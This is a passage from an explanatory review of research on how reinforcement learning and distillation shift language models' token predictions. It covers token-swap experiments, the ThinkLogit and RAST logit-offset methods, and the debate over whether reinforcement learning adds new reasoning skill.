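On MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, the choice of helper hardly matters. On GSM8K it changes the score by 31 points, and helpers that are better at maths produce better combinations. Using a larger Gemma-2 helper brought little benefit, so the helper's training seems to matter more than its size. Knowledge appears to come almost entirely from the base model, as the first view predicts. For maths, the words at uncertain positions affect more than tone, though a better helper may simply be better at getting the base model to write out its steps.

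### Swapping tokens between a base model and its trained version

*Sparse but Critical*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports a more precise test on competition maths. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One version used SimpleRL, which keeps the model fairly close to its starting point. The other used DAPO, which drops the penalty for drift and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. The DAPO model scored 44.8 percent on the 2024 AIME exam, compared with 25.5 percent for the SimpleRL model and 8.2 percent for the base model.

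The researchers measured the distance between two next-token distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint, *M*:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average.

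On text that the trained models wrote, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. This is partly because the researchers sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70 percent of the probability, and compared these shortened distributions. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.71 and the other gives it 0.99, both shortened distributions contain only that token and the divergence is exactly zero. The shortening doesn't fully explain the result, because the researchers still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions when they estimated the full distributions.

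To test whether the few large differences mattered, the researchers mixed the two models while generating an answer, a procedure they call cross-sampling. One model supplies the tokens by default. At every position, the procedure measures the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 for this base model, the next token comes from the other model. Forward swaps insert the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, and reverse swaps do the opposite. The researchers could also stop after a fixed number of swaps and generate the rest of the answer with the default model alone.

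The table gives the average number of tokens swapped in each answer, leaving out cases where both models had picked the same token.

| Exam and training | Direction | Tokens swapped | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
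| AIME 2024, DAPO | reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | forward | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

With SimpleRL, swapping in 38 tokens from the trained model tripled the base model's accuracy on the 2024 exam, and swapping in 29 tokens from the base model erased the trained model's gain. DAPO needed far more swaps in both directions. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Each exam has only 30 problems, but the researchers drew 32 answers to each problem. The pattern was similar for Mistral-Small-24B.

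Reverse swaps are harder to interpret than forward ones. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, but they led the model to wrong answers. On the 2025 exam they pushed accuracy slightly below the base model's, which suggests that the swaps do more than remove what training added. A model that has learned to continue its own kind of reasoning may do badly after words it would rarely choose.

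### The new tokens were already likely

Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the two models had the same top token about 30 percent of the time and differed only in the probability they gave it. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80 percent of these positions for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 percent of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

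A position counts as shifted only if the base model ranks its token below third, so most of the tokens that mattered in the maths answers would have counted as marginal or even unshifted. Accuracy could therefore triple even when the share of shifted tokens is close to zero.

Both can be true because the probabilities multiply. If the base model gave each of the 38 inserted tokens a probability of 0.2, each would be an ordinary choice, but the probability of choosing all 38 would be about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. The base model still solved 8.2 percent of the problems without help, so there must be many other ways to reach a right answer.

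Lists of changed words can also mislead. "The" was among the tokens that the DAPO model produced most often at high-divergence positions, although most occurrences of "the" showed very little divergence. In a worked solution, a choice between "the" and "a number" can commit the next sentence to a particular quantity, and classing "the" as a stylistic token would miss that effect.

Not all training produces sparse changes. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 42,000 worked answers from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Predictions changed at many more positions, throughout the answer, and the new top tokens more often came from outside the base model's top three. In a separate comparison using the same amount of data and the same number of steps, the total change in the weights, relative to their size, was about 0.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 percent after reinforcement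 learning.

The difference comes partly from how the two methods learn. Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the example answers contain, including words the model would never have written. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model has sampled itself, so a token with a probability of one in a thousand seldom appears and can seldom be rewarded. Finding mostly familiar tokens after reinforcement learning is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning needs no others. *Sparse but Critical* cautions that the rare cases in which training promotes an unlikely token may matter, since they were more common in the stronger DAPO model.

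### Choosing where to swap

The figure of 38 tokens leaves out most of the trained model's contribution. Cross-sampling runs the trained model at every position, roughly 1,000 in each of these answers, to compute the divergence between the two models' distributions. At the other 960 or so positions, it still used the trained model's prediction to decide to keep the base model's choice.

Specifying which 38 of 1,000 positions to change takes about 230 bits if nothing in the text helps to predict them. Specifying which of the base model's top three tokens to use at each of those positions takes at most 60 bits. By this rough estimate, most of the information is in the choice of positions, which came from the trained model.

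A base model is often uncertain where training has changed its prediction, so the text does help somewhat in finding those positions. *Nudging* used this uncertainty to find useful positions without a large aligned model. For SimpleRL, too, the large divergences occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. But DAPO also changed predictions that the base model had been confident in, and a rule based on uncertainty would miss those. When the Qwen team instead swapped in the DAPO model's tokens at random positions on the 2024 exam, accuracy rose only slowly.

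### Disagreement in longer reasoning

In ordinary chat, disagreement fades as the answer goes on, so later tokens add less and less to the sum in the chain rule. Disagreement between reasoning and ordinary models persists. At the rate of about 30 percent that Li and colleagues found late in an answer, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would contain about 1,500 disagreements. Even when given the earlier text, an ordinary model doesn't continue it like a reasoning model.

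Within a sentence, the rate dropped from about 40 percent at the first token to about 15 percent several tokens later. Li and colleagues used this pattern to divide the writing between two models. A strong reasoning model writes the first few tokens of a sentence and continues until a weaker model's top token has matched its own several times in a row. The weaker model then finishes the sentence. The weaker model also writes some randomly chosen sentences entirely on its own.

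On four sets of hard maths and science questions, this preserved 86 to 100 percent of the strong model's performance and cut computation by 30 to 50 percent. At least half of the computation remained, and presumably most of it was used to run the strong model, which suggests that the weaker model needed a lot of help. The weaker model may also be a small reasoning model, which already agrees with the strong one at most positions, so the result doesn't show that a few opening words can make a base model reason.

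When Zhang and colleagues trained models on problems derived from computer programs, GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did, and it shifted different words. The words shifted by supervised fine-tuning included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", many of which belong to the wording of the training problems. Those shifted by GRPO included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning taught the models how to present a solution, while GRPO adjusted the reasoning. The lists are only weak evidence for this, because a word such as "sum" could be part of either the presentation or the reasoning.

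The size of the change also depends on the measure here. In one of the GRPO runs, on Qwen3-8B, answers grew to about 1,330 tokens. An answer of that length would have fewer than three shifted tokens and about 64 marginal ones if 0.2 percent of tokens were shifted and 4.8 percent were marginal. Divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004 throughout that run. If this is an average per token, as is usual in GRPO, the total over the whole answer could be as high as 5.3. A typical answer would then be up to 200 times as likely after training as before.

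The number of shifted tokens also did not track the improvement. On 100 small mazes that were not in the training data, Qwen3-8B solved 22 percent before training, 22 percent after fine-tuning and 40 percent after GRPO. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model averaged slightly higher on general reasoning after fine-tuning (51.2) than after GRPO (50.2).

### When outside help counts as evidence of skill

Cross-sampling leaves it uncertain how much of the trained model's ability the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, already had. The base model could carry out the steps between the swaps, but the trained model chose where to swap. Similarly, a chess player who receives a grandmaster's move three times in a game may beat an opponent she would otherwise lose to. She must have played the rest of the game well enough to use the advice, but recognising the three moments when her own move would have lost is a large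 part of a grandmaster's skill.

An intervention is better evidence that a model already had a skill when it depends less on the particular problem. The clearest case is the opening "Okay" that Wang and colleagues added to Olmo-3-7B's answers, because it was the same for every problem. The last-letters result is nearly as clear, since the helper could hardly do the task itself. On the harder problems that Zhang, Lu and colleagues used, a fixed first word recovered much less of the gain from reinforcement learning than tokens that the trained model chose for each problem.

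If competence means what a model can do under suitable conditions, a prompt or a fixed opening is a reasonable condition, but a more skilled model that checks every token is not. With that much help, a base model would count as competent at anything its helper could do. A fairer test would choose the positions by a rule that doesn't use the trained model, such as the base model's uncertainty, and take the replacement tokens from a helper that can't solve the problems. If accuracy on AIME still rose from 8 to 25 percent, the base model would have had the skill and needed only a prompt to use it. If it didn't, the ability to recognise the decisive positions and choose good tokens there would be a strong candidate for what reinforcement learning had added.

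## Whether a logit offset can carry trained reasoning

When researchers add a small reasoning model's logit offset to a large base model, the large model may start checking its steps and solve more problems. If the offset elicited a skill the large model already had, reasoning training looks more like teaching a model when to use what it knows. Otherwise, the small model supplied a skill that it gained in training and the large model lacked.

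### How to tell eliciting from supplying

An offset can both elicit a skill and supply one in the same answer. It elicits a skill when it raises the probability of "Wait" after a faulty step and the large model then finds the mistake itself, and supplies one when it raises the probability of the right digit in a sum that the large model would have got wrong.

A useful baseline is the small reasoning model, or guide, working alone. If it scores as high as the combination, the large model may be contributing nothing.

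Another is to give the large base model many attempts at each problem. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Exactly *k* attempts would give a noisy figure, so they usually draw a larger number, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78. At high *k*, pass@*k* detects skills that a model rarely shows. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

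Problems that neither model solves alone, even in many attempts, are the most informative, but success on them still doesn't show where the skill came from. Suppose a solution needs a good plan and then a careful check. The large model plans well nine times in ten but checks carefully only once in 10,000 tries, and the guide's rates are the reverse. Each model alone would have about a 98 percent chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. An offset that transferred the guide's checking without changing the large model's planning would raise the success rate to 81 percent, with each model supplying part of the skill.

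### A small guide for a model 21 times its size

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkLogit, a version of the proxy-tuning sum. The large model is Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. The guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a small maths model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. The offset is the guide's logits minus those of the maths model before that fine-tuning.

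They drew eight answers to each question and cut each one off at 8,192 tokens. The tests were two years of AIME, an easier competition called AMC, the hardest level of MATH-500, the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The fully trained model in the table is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on the same 800,000 examples as the guide. The last column gives the gap closed by plain ThinkLogit.

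| Test (% correct) | Large base | Guide alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit, retrained guide | Fully trained 32B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 26% |
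| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 | 21% |
| Average | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 | 30% |

The average rose by 7.5 points, a relative gain of 21.5 percent. ThinkLogit closed 45 percent of the gap to s1.1-32B, a weaker model tuned on only 1,000 long solutions.

The evidence is mixed on whether the guide supplied the reasoning or elicited it from the large model. On AIME 2025, with eight answers to each of 30 problems, the combination got only one more of the 240 answers right than the guide did alone, so the guide could have supplied the whole improvement. On GPQA, the guide scored 28.9 percent, where guessing would score 25, yet its offset raised the large model's score by 4.9 points. A guide that weak at graduate-level science can hardly have supplied the knowledge. The LiveCodeBench results also favour elicitation, since the guide scored 12 points below the model it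 improved. But the length limit probably lowered the guide's own scores, because it writes long solutions, so it may be more capable than the table suggests.

The retrained guide brought the relative gain to 24.2 percent. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of answers to maths questions, each with a correct answer from one of the two models and an incorrect answer from the other. The guide thus learnt to correct the large model's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone. The 24.2 percent is weaker evidence of elicitation because the training put corrections into the offset. On coding, the score fell from 54.1 to 52.4.

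A 7B guide raised the score to 35.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.9 on AMC, much higher than with the 1.5B guide, closing about two thirds of the gap on both. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the offset transfers the guide's reasoning ability and not just a wordy style. This is plausible, although a better guide may also be better at prompting the large model to check its work at the right moment. They give no scores for the 7B guide alone, so the large model's contribution is unknown.

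The same Qwen guide improved three large models from other developers on MATH-500, after the researchers matched tokens across vocabularies by spelling. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so learning to behave like an assistant can't explain these gains.

### Problems solved in eight attempts

An earlier version of the ThinkLogit paper reported pass@8 and concluded that ThinkLogit with a retrained guide extends the range of problems the large model can solve. These are the numbers of problems each system solved at least once, converted from percentages.

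| Test | Problems | Large base | Guide alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit, retrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 38 | 36 |

The counts don't show that any combination solved a problem that neither model could solve alone. If the base model and the guide had no solved problems in common, they could have solved 22 AIME 2024 problems and 18 AIME 2025 problems between them, and no combination solved more in either year. Lists of the problems each system solved would show whether the combinations solved any that both models missed.

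In the earlier version, the method was also sensitive to its settings. The researchers left the offset out for the first 100 tokens because using it from the start could make the model repeat itself. Without that delay, accuracy on AMC was 50.9 percent, below the unmodified base model's 57.2 percent. Halving the offset lowered accuracy to 36.6 percent, and increasing it by half lowered accuracy to 41.9 percent. If the offset only supplied useful hints, half of it should still have helped. Perhaps the weaker offset stopped the large model from writing its usual short solutions but didn't guide it enough to finish long ones.

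Making the answers longer didn't help on its own either. When the researchers forced the model to continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, it wrote about 8,000 tokens per answer and scored 49.1 percent on AMC.

### Guides trained by reinforcement learning

The 1.5B guide in the main experiment learnt from a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation. The earlier version also used a guide trained by reinforcement learning on just two maths questions. Its offset raised Qwen2.5-32B's average on four sets of maths problems from 32.7 to 36.8 percent. Most of the gain came from the harder MATH-500 problems, while the AMC score stayed at 57.2.

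Training on two questions can't teach much mathematics, so it must mainly have elicited what the small model could already do. But the offset might still supply that skill to the large model. The small model began as a maths specialist, and if training made it favour steps it could already work out, the offset would make those steps more likely in the large model too.

In *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), all the guides were trained with reinforcement learning. The method is proxy-tuning with a strength coefficient $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1 in their main experiments. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning changes how a model reasons rather than what it knows, and that this change depends little on the model's size. They added offsets from 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 to larger models in the same family, and sampled 32 answers to each problem. The table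 shows the 14B offset's effect on the 32B base model. Minerva contains undergraduate science problems, and OlympiadBench contains problems from mathematical olympiads.

| Test (% correct) | 32B base | 14B guide alone | 32B with 14B offset | 32B trained directly | Gap closed, offset | Gap closed, guide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% | 46% |
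| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% | 36% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% | 89% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% | 58% |

On average, the combination closed 85 percent of the gap. The 14B guide alone closed about 65 percent, which weakens the support this result gives the hypothesis. The combination beat the guide on every test, but by an average of only 2.7 points. Smaller guides helped less. With the 7B offset, the combination closed 63 percent of the gap.

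The base scores may also be too low. The researchers used greedy decoding for the base models and sampling for all the others. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-32B answered one of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly, or 3.3 percent, but the same model averaged 14.6 percent in the ThinkLogit experiments. If its true accuracy is closer to 14.6 percent, the offset contributed much less on that test than the reported scores suggest.

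Accuracy was less sensitive to the strength of this offset than to the strength of ThinkLogit's. On MATH-500, it stayed fairly high for $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 1.5 and peaked at 0.5. Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than distillation does, so a partial offset may keep the large model's output closer to what it would normally produce.

### Do small and large models change in the same way?

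Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues fed 50 answers from the trained 32B model to its base model. The base model's top token matched the answer at 95.2 percent of positions, and the match rates for the 7B and 14B models were slightly higher. Most mismatches were at words that begin a check or a new approach.

Models of different sizes can have similar percentages but change at different positions or in different directions. To compare the changes directly, the researchers calculated each model pair's offset on the same text and measured the cosine similarity between the offsets, which is highest when they raise and lower the same tokens' logits in the same proportions. The small pair's offset closed more of the gap when it was more similar to the large pair's. This fits the hypothesis, although the evidence comes from a handful of pairs in one family.

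With the offset added, the 32B base model matched the trained model's tokens at 96.4 percent of positions. The offset removed only about a quarter of the mismatches between the two models, although the best offset closed most of the gap in accuracy. The base model with an offset apparently reaches many right answers by choosing different tokens than the directly trained model would.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning's reach

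Whether an offset from reinforcement learning could supply a new skill depends partly on whether such training creates new skills. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly doesn't. They compared base and trained models on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts.

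In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Trained problems, pass@1 | Trained problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Average accuracy rose throughout training, while the share of problems that the model could solve at all slowly fell. On AIME 2024, another trained version of this model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved. In coding, the base model solved all but one of the 20 listed problems that the trained model solved.

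With so many attempts, some correct answers will be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so about 1,000 random guesses would include the correct one more than 60 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and on AIME it had one for five of the six clear cases. But readers can miss errors. One base-model solution that they print as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. Luck is less likely to explain the coding results, since guesses rarely pass a program's tests.

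They also found that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens fairly high probability on average. But a few dozen decisive choices hardly affect that average in a long answer.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training would stay within the base model's reach. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group:

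$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, every $A_i$ is zero, so the reward provides no learning signal on the problems that would extend the model's abilities.

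Their remedy was to pick 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continue with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five starting models was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning can't help extend what a model can solve, but it supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions brought in material from outside the model.

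Other researchers, whom Cai and colleagues cite, reply that trained models do better when grading also considers the reasoning, or that longer training extends the range of problems they can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of the distilled 1.5B model that served as ThinkLogit's guide. The model's scores rose by 14.7 percent in maths and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. The size of the gain on logic puzzles suggests that training did more than tidy the answers, but higher scores alone can't show that the original model would have failed in hundreds of attempts.

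Differences in training length may explain part of the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training of a 1.5B model mainly taught it to put answers where the marking program could find them. After 2,000 more steps, its accuracy, ignoring formatting, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

### How each side reads the offset results

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues in support of their method, because if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a small model's shift should also work for a large model that already contains those solutions. The GPQA result and the guide trained on two questions also fit this reading.

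The same scores could also be explained by training creating skill and the offset carrying that skill from the small model to the large one. Larger guides did better in both studies, and in RAST the 14B guide outperformed the 32B base model on every test. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised a 7B model's pass@k well above its base model's at every *k* they tried. ThinkLogit's main guide was a distilled model, so its offset could carry new skill even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning.

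RAST's pass@k results are not enough to decide between the two. The combination matched or beat the directly trained model on all six tests at up to 32 attempts, and beat the base model on some. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the combination pools knowledge from different models, which would mean the guide supplies some of that knowledge. But base models in the other study often needed more than 32 attempts to show their full range.

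ThinkLogit's failures show most clearly what its offset lacks. In a game where players remove one or four tokens from a pile, the combined model correctly derived that a pile of 21 is a winning position, then listed it as a losing one. The error hid the pattern it needed, and it continued through the piles one by one until it ran out of space. In a problem about placing digits in a grid, it assumed that the digits in the top row add up to 9. When this led to a contradiction, it wrote "Wait" and repeatedly returned to the question's example, but never dropped the assumption. Yue and colleagues print a correct solution to the same grid problem, in which the digits add up to 8. They found it among 2,048 unguided samples from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model less than a quarter the size of ThinkLogit's.
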